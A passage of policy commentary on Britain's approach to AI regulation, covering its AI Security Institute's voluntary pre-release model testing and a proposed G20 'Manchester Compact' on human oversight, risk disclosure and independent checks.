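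Britain has neither the EU's market nor California's companies. Its AI Security Institute tests some American models before their release, but only because the developers agree to it. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. In September a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill, but Burnham wants international agreement on these principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

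The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a G20 agreement that both took seriously could cover training runs and internal models that European law can't. Both would have to consent, and the US government has so far resisted foreign rules for its AI companies. If the agreement required only disclosure, other countries would have to rely on what developers choose to tell them, as the Commission does now. Independent checks could solve this problem if the host governments let foreign experts see the compute records and test models before release.
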